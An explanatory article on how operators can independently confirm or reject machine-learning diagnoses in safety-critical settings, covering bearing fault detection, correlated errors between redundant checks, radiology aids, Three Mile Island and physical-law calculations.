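# Independent means for operators to confirm or reject a machine-learning analysis in safety-critical systems

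## What it means to check a machine's conclusion independently

An independent check on a machine-learning analysis tests whether the analysis is right without relying on the model that produced it. Such checks are most needed in safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Examples in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) include reactor controls, flight controls, radiation therapy machines and power plants. In each system, an operator, such as a radiologist, control-room engineer or missile-warning officer, has to act on, confirm or reject the model's output. For a check to work, independent evidence has to exist and the operator has to use it. Even in a control room with good instruments, operators may not consult them once the software has given its answer.

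A model might read an industrial generator's vibration and report that a shaft bearing is failing. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, describe a similar case at a fictional plant in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which they published with agencies from five other countries in December 2025. The plant wants 30 days' warning of a failure, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The only risk the agencies list for the project is that the plant might replace equipment too early.

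A false alarm is a report of a problem that does not exist, and a miss is a real problem that a check fails to report. GE Vernova warns in *Early Generator Bearing Vibration Detection at a Combined-Cycle Plant* that unchecked vibration can seize a bearing and damage the rotor. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) consider misses much more costly than false alarms in industrial maintenance, and they object to scoring programs by plain accuracy because it treats the two errors alike. If one bearing in a hundred has a fault, a program that always answers "healthy" is right 99% of the time but misses every fault.

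When the alarm appears, the operator can approve it, read whatever explanation the software offers, or pull up the vibration record and look at the same data the software analyzed. A technician can go to the machine and take a separate vibration or temperature reading, or the plant can stop the generator and open the bearing housing. Any of these checks may lead to the same signature in the maintenance log, but they differ greatly in how much people learn about the bearing.

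### Approval, explanation and evidence

An operator who has only the alarm and always approves it will be right exactly as often as the model, so the approval adds no information. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to do nothing because the system gave no alarm, despite contrary evidence. It can make an operator's approval equally uninformative even when the operator has better evidence.

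An explanation does add information, but that information is about the model. One common form is an attribution map, which marks the parts of the input that drove the output. Such a map can show that the model reached its conclusion for a bad reason. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background, and an operator who saw a similar reliance on irrelevant features in a bearing diagnosis would have grounds to distrust it. A map that looks sensible is much weaker evidence that the diagnosis is correct. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* that the map supplies no reference value against which to compare the result, so an expert has to judge by eye whether it is physically plausible.

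Explanations in prose can also contain unsupported claims. Chen and colleagues had a language model write maintenance reports from a diagnosis, and 10–12% of the reports contained such claims even when detailed instructions prohibited them. Fine-tuning reduced this to 2%. Even a report with no unsupported claims would only restate the diagnosis, whether or not the diagnosis was right.

To check a model's conclusion about a bearing independently, operators need evidence about the bearing that does not pass through the model. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to validate AI output with "alternative sensors", including human senses, vibration and temperature sensors, and voltage readings. They list explainable AI as a separate measure and consider it an open question whether explanation techniques are adequate for industrial control.

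### What a check can share with the model

An independent check must at least bypass the model, but it can still fail along with the model through a common-cause failure, in which one fault, such as a bad sensor, stale data or a wrong definition, makes several checks fail at once. Nuclear engineers worked on this problem well before machine learning reached their plants. Preckshot's 1994 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, describes six ways in which two safety systems can differ, namely in their people, design, software, physical function, sensed signals and equipment. He also warned against assuming that two systems differ without checking, because two suppliers may sell the same manufacturer's circuit board under their own labels.

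To judge how independent a check is from a learned model, it is enough to ask what the two share at four levels. They share the physical measurement if both depend on the same sensor or, more loosely, on the same physical effect. They share the stored data if both read the same record, so a wrong timestamp or mislabelled signal affects both. They share definitions and assumptions if both rely on the same ones, such as the bearing type, the shaft speed, or how much wear counts as a failure. They share judgment if the person checking has already seen the model's answer and reasons from it.

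| Action | Physical measurement | Stored data | Definitions and assumptions | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the alarm | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Read the explanation | Shared | Shared | Shared | Largely shared |
| Look at the same data | Shared | Shared | Separate if the operator works out independently what a fault should look like | Operator knows of the alarm |
| Take a new vibration reading | New sensor, same physical effect | Separate | Often shared: same bearing data, same limits | Operator knows of the alarm |
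| Take a temperature reading | Separate | Separate | Mostly separate | Operator knows of the alarm |
| Open the machine | Separate | Separate | Shares at most the definition of a failure | Inspector usually knows of the alarm |

Looking at the same data the model used can still be a useful check on a bearing diagnosis. A damaged spot on the inner ring produces an impact each time a rolling element passes over it, at a rate that follows from the bearing's dimensions and the shaft speed. An engineer can calculate that rate without the model and look for it in the data.

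Chen and colleagues built a version of this comparison into the diagnosis. Their network outputs a fault type and a fault frequency, and software compares that frequency with the theoretical one. They measured how well the gap between the two frequencies separated wrong diagnoses from right ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The gap scored 0.970 and 0.871 on two public datasets. The network's own confidence scored higher, at 0.983 and 0.969, so the argument for comparing frequencies depends on the diagnoses in which the network was highly confident, where the gap still identified some of the errors. Only the theoretical frequency is independent of the model, since the same network derives the other frequency from the same vibration signal. The theoretical frequency will also be wrong if the maintenance log lists the wrong bearing type.

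*Condition Monitoring of Horizontal Sieving Screens* describes a case from a calcium carbonate plant in which a finding was checked at successive levels. Engineers found a vibration component at about 141 Hz in a machine that sieves material by shaking it. An online calculator from SKF, a bearing manufacturer, matched that frequency to damage on the inner ring. This calculation was separate but still depended on the vibration measurement. Someone then looked at the bearing and found the surface pitted over about a third of its circumference, which a faulty vibration sensor could not have caused.

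Independence in the judgment column is the hardest to achieve, because every action in the table starts from the alarm. An inspector who expects a cracked ring may mistake an ordinary scratch for the start of a crack. Preckshot suggests having different people calibrate redundant instruments, so that one person's systematic error does not affect all of them. A plant could similarly send a technician to measure every bearing on the shaft without saying which one the model flagged.

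### Confirming, rejecting and catching a miss

A check that can confirm an alarm may be almost useless for rejecting it. Temperature is the clearest example, because a failing bearing eventually runs hot, but according to the sieving-screen engineers, temperature measurements at scheduled inspections reveal a defect only in the late stages of damage. The model in the fictional plant is supposed to give 30 days' warning, so the technician would quite likely find a cool bearing even if the alarm were true.

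A hot reading can support a damage alarm much more strongly than a cool reading counts against it. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in 100 bearings with early damage feel hot, and 2 in 100 healthy ones do. A hot reading is then five times as likely if the damage is real (a likelihood ratio of 5), so an operator who began at even odds should now put the chance of damage at 83%. Cool readings occur in 90 of the damaged bearings and 98 of the healthy ones, a ratio of 0.92, so a cool reading would instead lower the operator's initial estimate from 50% to 48%. To reject the alarm, the operator needs evidence that would be unlikely if the alarm were true, such as a clean surface inside the opened bearing. If inspectors miss only 5 in 100 damaged surfaces and never condemn a sound one, a clean finding would lower the same initial estimate from 50% to about 5%.

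*Cooperative Hybrid Modelling and Dimensionality Reduction for a Failure Monitoring Application* describes some of the limitations of other checks. Acoustic sensors pick up cracking but also outside noise, so they can raise false alarms. Analysis of metal particles in the lubricant detects severe faults well but may miss early ones. An operator who wants to reject an early alarm therefore has fewer useful instruments than are installed.

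Operators need to be able to reject alarms because most may be false even when the model is fairly good. Vieira and colleagues tested a neural network on bearings it had not met in training. When set to catch 90% of inner-ring faults in one dataset, the network also raised false alarms in 6.5% of the cases without such a fault. Suppose a company runs 10,000 bearings and 100 of them have inner-ring damage. At those rates, the network would flag 90 of the damaged bearings and about 650 others, so roughly one alarm in eight would be real. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to compare the number of false positives with the base rate of true ones.

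If a second check runs after every alarm and rejects 95% of the false alarms but also, by mistake, 10% of the true ones, false alarms drop from about 650 to about 32, while misses rise from 10 to 19. A check that runs only after an alarm cannot reduce misses, however independent it is, because nobody applies it to the bearings the model did not flag. Catching misses requires a check that runs regardless of the model's output, such as a technician's regular round with a handheld probe, an inspection at fixed intervals, or a simple vibration limit that shuts the generator down automatically.

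### Why a learned model is harder to check than an instrument

Operators have always had to doubt their instruments. In the forum thread *Generator Tripping on Seismic Probe*, an engineer describes a typical case. A generator shut down because its seismic probes, a type of vibration sensor, read above the limit, while its proximity probes, which sense the position of the shaft, showed nothing unusual. The instrument team knocked on the seismic probes to test their response, then checked the cabling and electronic cards, and found nothing wrong. They couldn't explain the shutdown, but they knew what to test because a probe has a specified response and the shutdown logic has a written limit. A technician can therefore follow a reading from the sensor to the trip and check at each step whether the part met its specification.

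The technician can test the sensor that feeds a learned model, but has no written rule for checking the step from vibration signal to "failing bearing". The model's specification, as the National Academies put it, is a set of training examples, and that set is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Engineers cannot find the gaps by inspecting the millions of numerical parameters inside a large network. The established methods for validating safety software don't carry over easily either, because they depend on having a specification.

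A model can score well in tests and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. Bearing models commonly score close to 100% in published tests, but Vieira and colleagues review several earlier studies in which accuracy fell to around 40–60% when training and test data were separated more strictly. The usual tests allow recordings of the same physical bearing into both sets, so a model can learn to recognise the bearing and recall its label. These tests therefore don't show how well the model would work after a maintenance crew fits a new bearing. Of the 18 papers from 2025 that Vieira and colleagues examined, eight split their recordings at random, nine split them by operating condition such as load, and one did not describe its split. None reported keeping the test bearings out of training. Vieira and colleagues also ran a simulation in which no valid method could exceed 90.3% accuracy, and the flawed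 kind of test gave higher scores than that.

A model's confidence score comes from the same network as its diagnosis, so Chen and colleagues consider a confidently wrong answer hard to flag from the score alone. Developers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but the National Academies explain that a network learns only the features its training task required, so a new kind of fault that differs in some other respect can go undetected. *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (2024) reports results for four methods of flagging untrustworthy diagnoses. On average, they caught between 70% and 97.5% of the unfamiliar data and also flagged 9–15% of the familiar data. In the worst scenario, two of the methods caught only 41% of the unfamiliar data, and the rest would have reached an operator unflagged.

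## How much a second check adds when errors are correlated

A second check can catch errors that a model's own safeguards miss, but it catches fewer if it tends to fail on the same cases. Suppose a machine misses 6.8% of real problems and a human working separately misses 10.5%. If the two checks are conditionally independent, both will miss 0.71% of problems, the product of the two rates, or 71 in 10,000. Conditional independence means that once the truth is fixed, an error by one check does not change the chance of an error by the other. But some problems are harder to detect than others, and if the same ones are hard for both checks, the share that both miss can be several times higher.

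### The chance that both miss

Let x stand for one real problem, such as a damaged bearing or a tumour on a scan. The human misses it with probability h(x) and the machine with probability m(x). If they examine it separately, the chance that both miss it is h(x) × m(x). Averaging this product over all real problems, with each kind weighted by how often it occurs, gives

P(both miss) = E[h × m] = E[h]E[m] + Cov(h,m)

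where E means the average. The first term on the right is the product of the two average miss rates. The second is the covariance, which is positive if the human tends to miss the same problems as the machine, zero if the two tendencies are unrelated, and negative if each does better where the other does worse.

In the example, 90% of the problems are easy and 10% are hard:

| Problems | Share | Machine misses | Human misses | Both miss |
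|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| All | 100% | 6.8% | 10.5% | 3.09% |

The human and the machine both miss 3.09% of the problems, over four times the 0.71% expected if their errors were independent. Almost all of these joint misses are hard problems. Testing the human alone would give only the human's overall miss rate of 10.5%, but the human misses 45% of the problems the machine has missed, which is where the human's help matters most.

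The correlation in the example comes entirely from the difficulty of the problems, since nobody copied anybody else. Keeping the human and the machine apart prevents one from influencing the other, but it does not reduce this correlation.

The same average miss rates can also give a much better result if the machine's hard problems are a different 10% from the human's. Suppose the machine misses 50% of its hard problems and 2% of all others, while the human misses 60% of the problems hard for humans and 5% of all others. The averages are still 6.8% and 10.5%, but only 0.45% of problems are now missed by both. This is lower than the 0.71% for independent checks because the covariance between the two miss rates is negative.

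### Similar methods and different methods

Much of this theory comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority output. The method was supposed to make software very reliable because separate teams would make different mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, questioned that assumption. They imagined the population of programs that programmers might write for a task and asked what proportion would fail on each input. Two programs drawn at random from this population have the same probability of failing on any given input, so h and m are the same function. The covariance of a function with itself is its variance, which is positive unless every input is equally difficult. When difficulty varies, separately written programs therefore fail together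 more often, on average, than independence predicts.

Two coin tosses can be correlated even when neither affects the other. In one example, each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected from independent tosses. A tail on the first coin makes it more likely that the 60% condition applies, and therefore that the second coin will also land tails.

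The gap between independent and correlated failures is much larger when failures are rare. In an illustration by Eckhardt and Lee, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and at most 10% of programs fail on any one input. A single program then fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because the failures are concentrated on a few difficult inputs, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs. If more than half of the programs fail on some inputs, adding programs makes the vote more likely to go wrong on those inputs.

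The same reasoning applies to physical equipment. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, either of which is enough. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely than usual to fail too. In the extreme case, where a tenth of conditions stop every pump of that type and the rest stop none, two pumps are no more reliable than one.

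Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions produced by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so the covariance between the two difficulty functions replaces the variance, and it can be negative. For that, the second method has to do better than its own average on the cases where the first does badly, not merely be unaffected by whatever troubles the first. The human does this on the machine's hard group in the second version of the example.

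Littlewood thinks negative covariance may be very rare in practice, but using different methods can help without it. In his example, which uses invented failure records, two types of component failed in an estimated 18% and 16% of demands. A system with one of each, needing only one to work, failed in 6.6% of demands. Two components of the same type failed together in 9.1% or 7.6%, depending on the type. Mixing the types was therefore the best choice, but the mixed pair still failed more than twice as often as it would have if the failures were independent, which would give 2.9% (18% × 16%).

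### The experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the work. Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, because a common set might have filtered out shared faults.

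They then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared its 241 outputs per case with those of a heavily tested reference program. Any difference counted as a failure. Individually, the programs were very reliable, with six of the 27 never failing and 23 giving correct results in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

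Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. More than one student overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a line. These two mistakes came from gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, and Knight and Leveson did not think any of the shared faults came from an unclear specification. In their preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so working at different universities did not prevent students from making the same mistakes.

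Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that the programming process was too casual, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. They thought a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. One also objected to counting it as a system failure when most versions failed at once but gave different wrong answers, because a voter would not then adopt a wrong answer.

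In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their own programs before the acceptance tests, and that the resulting failure rates were lower than those published for the UCLA experiments. On the definition of failure, they argued that a system that has to keep working has failed if it produces no answer. The critics had not tested independence in their own experiments, but Knight and Leveson pointed to a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities that also rejected it, using a development method close to the one the critics preferred.

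These replies answer the claim that poor workmanship explains the result, but the size of the effect could still differ elsewhere. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one application they studied and acknowledged that relying on students was a weakness of all the university experiments, including theirs.

The experiment also shows that a correlated second opinion can be valuable. On average, a single program failed in about 700 of the million cases, and a majority vote among three failed in about 40. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, the vote would have failed in about 1. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of roughly 17, but someone who had assumed independence would have expected a factor of several hundred.

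### A radiologist with a detection aid

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies this theory to a person working with a machine. In the example it models, software marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray, and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. The model covers only patients who have cancer, so every failure in it is a miss.

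If the reader examines the X-ray before looking at the aid's marks, the covariance formula gives the chance that the reader overlooks the cancer and the aid fails to mark it. But even when the reader sees the cancer or the aid marks it, the reader may judge the area harmless and send the patient home. The aid provides a second check on detecting the cancer but not on that judgment.

Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers would always follow this order, or that the marks would leave their judgment unaffected. They therefore built a second model that compares how often the reader misses a cancer when the aid has marked it and when it hasn't:

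P(reader misses) = P(aid marks it) × P(reader misses, if marked) + P(aid fails to mark it) × P(reader misses, if unmarked)

They worked through it with invented figures of a realistic size:

| Cancers | Share in screening | Aid fails to mark | Reader misses if marked | Reader misses if unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

With these figures, the reader and the aid together miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the aid's failures on easy cancers tenfold would reduce this only to 18.7%, because the reader finds those almost as often without a mark. The same improvement on difficult cancers would reduce it to 17.1%, although they make up only a tenth of the total. Even a perfect aid would leave 16.6% missed, because readers miss some cancers that the aid has marked.

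A plant manager or hospital choosing between two detection models should therefore consider which problems each model catches, as well as its average miss rate. The model that misses more overall can be the better choice if it is good at catching the problems its users tend to miss.

The proportion of difficult cases in a trial also has to match the proportion where people will use the system. Strigini and colleagues described a hypothetical trial in which 20% of the cancers were difficult, and the same reader and aid missed 23.5% of all the cancers. Their model can correct for the different mix if readers behave the same way in the trial and in practice. They thought this might not hold, for example if readers became less attentive as the aid improved.

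In the table, readers miss 40% of the marked difficult cancers and 90% of the unmarked ones. The marks may cause the difference, but the unmarked cancers may also just be fainter, in which case marking more of them would help less than the model predicts.

### What a second alarm is worth

False alarms can be correlated too, and Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose 1 in 1,000 cases has a real problem, and a model detects 95% of real problems but raises a false alarm in 1% of the other cases. In a million cases, the model detects 950 of the 1,000 real problems and raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

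A second channel is a source of evidence about the same question that does not pass through the model. In this example, it detects 90% of real problems, whether or not the model detected them, and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If its errors are independent of the model's, it confirms 855 of the 950 true alarms and about 500 of the 9,990 false ones. About 63% of the confirmed alarms are then true.

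If the second channel instead repeats 80% of the model's false alarms, it still confirms 855 true alarms but also 7,992 false ones. Only about 10% of confirmed alarms are then true, so the operator learns almost nothing from the confirmation. This could happen if both channels react to the same loose cable or to a harmless change in how the machine is running.

Likelihood ratios give the same result more directly. The odds before any alarm are 1 to 999, and the model's alarm multiplies them by 95 (95% divided by 1%). An independent confirmation then multiplies them by 18 (90% divided by 5%). When the second channel repeats 80% of the model's false alarms, its confirmation multiplies the odds by only 1.125 (90% divided by 80%).

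Testing the second channel on its own would not show whether its errors are correlated with the model's. The channel can repeat 80% of the model's false alarms and still have an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, because the model raises false alarms in only 1% of healthy cases. The operator needs to know how often the channel reports a problem when the model has raised a false alarm, and a supplier cannot measure that by testing the channel separately.

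Correlated errors also make a rejection less informative. If an independent second channel finds nothing after the model's alarm, the chance that the problem is real falls from about 9% to 1%. With the correlated channel, it falls only to 4.5%, because that channel repeats most of the model's false alarms and still misses a tenth of the real problems.

### Acting on either report or only on both

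An organisation with two checks must decide what to do when they disagree. It can act if either reports a problem, which reduces misses and increases false alarms, or act only if both do, which has the opposite effect. The next table applies both rules to the same million cases. In the correlated version, the second channel repeats 80% of the model's false alarms, as before, and now also misses half of the real problems the model misses.

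| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, correlated | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 50 | 50 | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Act if either reports | 5 | 25 | about 59,400 | about 51,900 |
| Act only if both report | 145 | 125 | about 500 | about 8,000 |

Correlated errors mainly reduce the benefit each rule is meant to provide. Acting on either report, which is meant to prevent misses, leaves 25 of them when errors are correlated and 5 when they are independent. Requiring both reports, which is meant to remove false alarms, leaves about 8,000 instead of 500. Correlation also slightly reduces false alarms under the first rule and misses under the second, because checks that fail together disagree less often.

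The best rule depends on how many false alarms an organisation would accept to avoid one miss. With independent errors, acting on either report prevents 45 misses but adds about 49,500 false alarms, so it is better than the model alone only if one miss is worse than about 1,100 false alarms. Requiring both reports removes about 9,500 false alarms but adds 95 misses, so it is better than the model alone only if one miss is less bad than about 100 false alarms. Between those values, acting on the model alone is best. With correlated errors, this range widens to about 27 to 1,700 false alarms per miss.

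A missed tumour may well be worse than 1,700 unnecessary follow-up scans, but a false launch warning could be far worse than most misses. Acting on a report from either channel also requires the second channel to examine every case, not just those the model has flagged.

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analysed an automated monitor and a human whose inputs are partly correlated. The alarm threshold that works best for the monitor alone is generally not the best for the pair. A developer who tunes a detection model before deciding who will check its alarms, and how, is therefore likely to choose the wrong threshold.

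### Whether the second check has to be human

People also share errors, as the 27 students did, and they can share them with machines, since a faint tumour is hard for both to detect. A second machine might therefore serve as well as a human, and it would be cheaper and not get tired.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems in place of students. They combined five coding tools with 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests, and 27 of those 48 never failed in a million further cases. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

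Using a different tool or language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs that were written in different languages and had both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

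There were 3.7 times as many joint failures as predicted, compared with ten times as many in the 1986 experiment. But this ratio depends heavily on which programs are in the set. Among the programs written in a single language, it ranged from 17 to 155. The lower ratio is therefore not good evidence that AI systems are more independent of each other than students are.

A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Much of this reduction came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times on its own. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, about as often as many of the faulty programs did alone, because two programs with the same mistake outvote a correct one. A different machine therefore protects well against an error that only one machine makes, but may not protect at all against one that most of them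 share.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, considers the objection for language models that write software and other models that check it. He concedes that people are not independent of one another, but his claim is about the covariance between a particular checker's errors and those of the system it checks. He expects this to be lower between a person and a model than between two models, because people and models learn in different ways from different material. He cites research on images altered to fool software, which reliably mislead other models but affect people only weakly and under severe time limits. This evidence is indirect, since a deliberately altered image is unlike an ordinary hard case, and he reports no new experiment.

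Ghanem treats independence as a property of each pair of analyst and checker, which has to be measured for that pair. He does not conclude that the checker always has to be human. He proposes dividing the observed rate of joint failures by the rate expected if the failures were independent. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates correlated errors. The ratio is 4.3 for the human and machine in the first example of this section.

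Buying the second model from a different company is weak evidence of a low ratio, because companies train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same underlying model. Ghanem also cites research in which language models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. Software that applies fixed rules can be a better second check than another model or a person, but only for the faults it was written to detect. One such check calculates a damaged bearing's theoretical frequency.

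A human checker can also lose independence. Ghanem expects a reviewer who sees the machine's answer first to share more of its errors than one who records a judgment before seeing it. If so, a second machine that hasn't seen the first machine's answer could be a better check than an expert who has seen it.

Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio separately for each type of fault and repeating the measurement whenever a model changes. This requires many real problems. Among 1,000 of them, the human and machine in the first example would both miss about 31, compared with 7 if their errors were independent. If one case in 1,000 contains a real problem, collecting 1,000 real problems would take about a million ordinary cases, so organisations may need seeded tests, in which testers place known errors among ordinary cases.

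## Where second evidence can come from

Few organisations know how often a proposed check would fail together with their model, but they can still compare checks by how much each one shares with the model. The table starts with those that share least. Every kind except the last, the model's own account of its answer, can serve as a second channel.

| Source of evidence | What goes in | What the operator sees | Typical time | What it still shares | Model errors it cannot reveal |
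|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inspection | The machine or patient itself | A crack, a leak, a smell of burning | Minutes on foot, hours or days if someone has to open the machine | At most the definition of a problem | A wrong forecast about a part that is still sound |
| Sensor on another physical quantity | A new measurement | A second reading | Seconds if already installed, otherwise minutes to hours | Sometimes cabling, power or a clock | Errors about a problem that does not yet affect that quantity |
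| Calculation from physical law | Measurements and known constants | A gap between the expected and reported values | Seconds to minutes | Usually some of the inputs | Errors in the shared inputs |
| Conventional program | The model's own input data | A pass or a named fault | Under a second | All the data | Bad data that looks normal, and faults nobody wrote a rule for |
| Second machine-learning model | Usually the same input data | A second verdict | Seconds | The data, and often training material | Errors that both models learned |
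| The model's explanation or confidence score | The same data and the model's internal values | Highlighted areas, a reason or a percentage | Immediate, plus reading time | Everything | Confident errors with a plausible explanation |

### Direct inspection

Direct inspection needs no sensor, stored record or calculation, so people often use it to judge the other checks. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) graded AI systems on 32 real patient cases against what had happened to each patient, including what surgeons found during surgery and which implant was in the body.

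Inspection is slow when someone has to stop a machine or operate on a patient, and taking a machine apart can introduce new faults. Human senses are faster, and an engineer can hear a grinding pump or smell hot insulation within minutes, but by then the damage is usually advanced. Inspection also shows only the present condition, so finding nothing wrong with a pump today doesn't refute a model's prediction that it will fail in a month. And if the alarm is for the wrong pump, the technician will correctly report that it is working properly while the faulty one keeps running.

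### A sensor on another physical quantity

A separate sensor is quicker than an inspection, but people have to know what it measures. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 is an example, although the plant used no machine learning. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. Its lamp on the control panel showed only whether the control system was sending the valve power to open, not the valve's position. When the lamp went out, the operators concluded that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and part of the reactor core melted.

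The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, described several other readings that could have revealed the open valve. A thermometer on the pipe leading from the valve recorded up to 285°F (about 140°C), and one of the plant's procedures treated 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. The operators discounted the heat because a slight leak had kept the pipe hot before the accident. Pressure and temperature rose in the tank that collected the escaping water, but its gauges were behind the main control panel, out of the operators' sight. Water also gathered at the bottom of the reactor building. The operators could have tested the valve by closing a second one in the same line and watching the pressure. The leak stopped when someone finally closed that second valve.

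A model that used the lamp's signal as input would also have indicated a closed valve, and so would any check based on that signal. The pipe thermometer was independent of the signal, but the earlier leak had made it weaker evidence, because a moderately hot pipe no longer distinguished an open valve from usual conditions.

### A CT scan after an AI reading of a chest X-ray

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung and kill the patient. On a chest X-ray, the only sign may be a thin line that a rib can hide. A second physician who looks at the same X-ray may miss what the software missed. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports similar overlap for magnified images of skin lesions. Dermatologists were less accurate on images that several AI systems had misclassified than on a control group of images. They also agreed with one another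 less, scoring 0.275 on the misclassified images and 0.456 on the controls, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Poor image quality explained some of the shared errors.

A CT scan provides a new measurement. It also uses X-rays, but takes them from many angles and reconstructs slices through the chest, so a rib no longer hides the air behind it. It could reveal that the original film was blurred or filed under the wrong name. Physicians have to choose whom to scan because a CT scan costs money, exposes the patient to more radiation and takes time in a crowded emergency department.

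Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, tested how an AI alert affects physicians' decisions to order a CT scan. They asked 231 physicians working in Turkish emergency departments to read 20 chest X-rays online. Ten X-rays came from patients with a pneumothorax, which was obvious in five cases and subtle in the other five. CT scans had confirmed the diagnosis in all 20 cases. The physicians first answered that they saw a pneumothorax, that they did not, or that they were not sure and would request a CT. They then saw the output of commercial software, which drew a box around any pneumothorax it found, and said whether they would order a CT.

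CT requests rose from 8.1% to 26.7% of answers. They rose from 9.0% to 40.6% for patients with a pneumothorax and from 7.1% to 12.8% for patients without one. In the subtle cases, physicians had first answered "no" 339 times, and the alert led them to request a CT in 211 of these. In the other 128, the alert was also correct, but they did not request the CT that would have settled the question.

The overall rise in CT requests overstates how many missed cases the scans would recover. Cırıl and colleagues counted a first answer as a CT request only if the physician was unsure, so a physician who saw the pneumothorax at once and later asked for a scan also added to the increase. Their published counts imply that such physicians accounted for 541 of the 777 changes towards a CT in patients with a pneumothorax, and that physicians who had first answered "no" accounted for the other 236. In about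 30% of the pairs of answers, the two answers were inconsistent. Without those pairs, requests rose only from 11.5% to 16.7%, and the rise among patients without a pneumothorax was no longer statistically significant.

The software was right about every film in the study, so the results cannot show how often a CT would catch its mistakes. They do suggest that some mistakes might go uncaught because physicians skip the CT when the software finds nothing. Physicians were unsure about 164 readings of films without a pneumothorax, and in 57 of those they dropped the CT after the software marked nothing. Cırıl and colleagues cite a comparison of four commercial tools that detected between 9% and 86% of small pneumothoraces. If physicians responded the same way to the weakest of these tools, they could often drop a CT that would have revealed a missed pneumothorax.

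### A calculation from physical law

Operators can check some of a model's conclusions by calculating what must be true. Suppose a plant pumps 100 litres of water a minute into a pipe system, 92 litres a minute flow out, and the amount inside stays constant. Then 8 litres a minute are escaping, even if a leak-detection model detects no leak. This calculation, called a mass balance, also works for kinds of leak that never appeared in the model's training data. But it cannot locate the leak, and if each flow meter may be wrong by 1%, a gap of less than about 2 litres a minute could be measurement error. If the model uses the same meters, a faulty one will distort both results.

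Radiotherapy relies heavily on independent recalculation. A planning system uses a CT scan to calculate how much radiation each part of the patient's body will receive, and a second program repeats the calculation with its own algorithm. Hospitals have used second calculations since the 1950s, according to *Monitor unit verification for Varian TrueBeam VMAT plans using Monte Carlo calculations*. *Report of AAPM Task Group 219 on independent calculation-based dose/MU verification* (2021) gives guidance on testing the second program and on how far the two results can acceptably differ.

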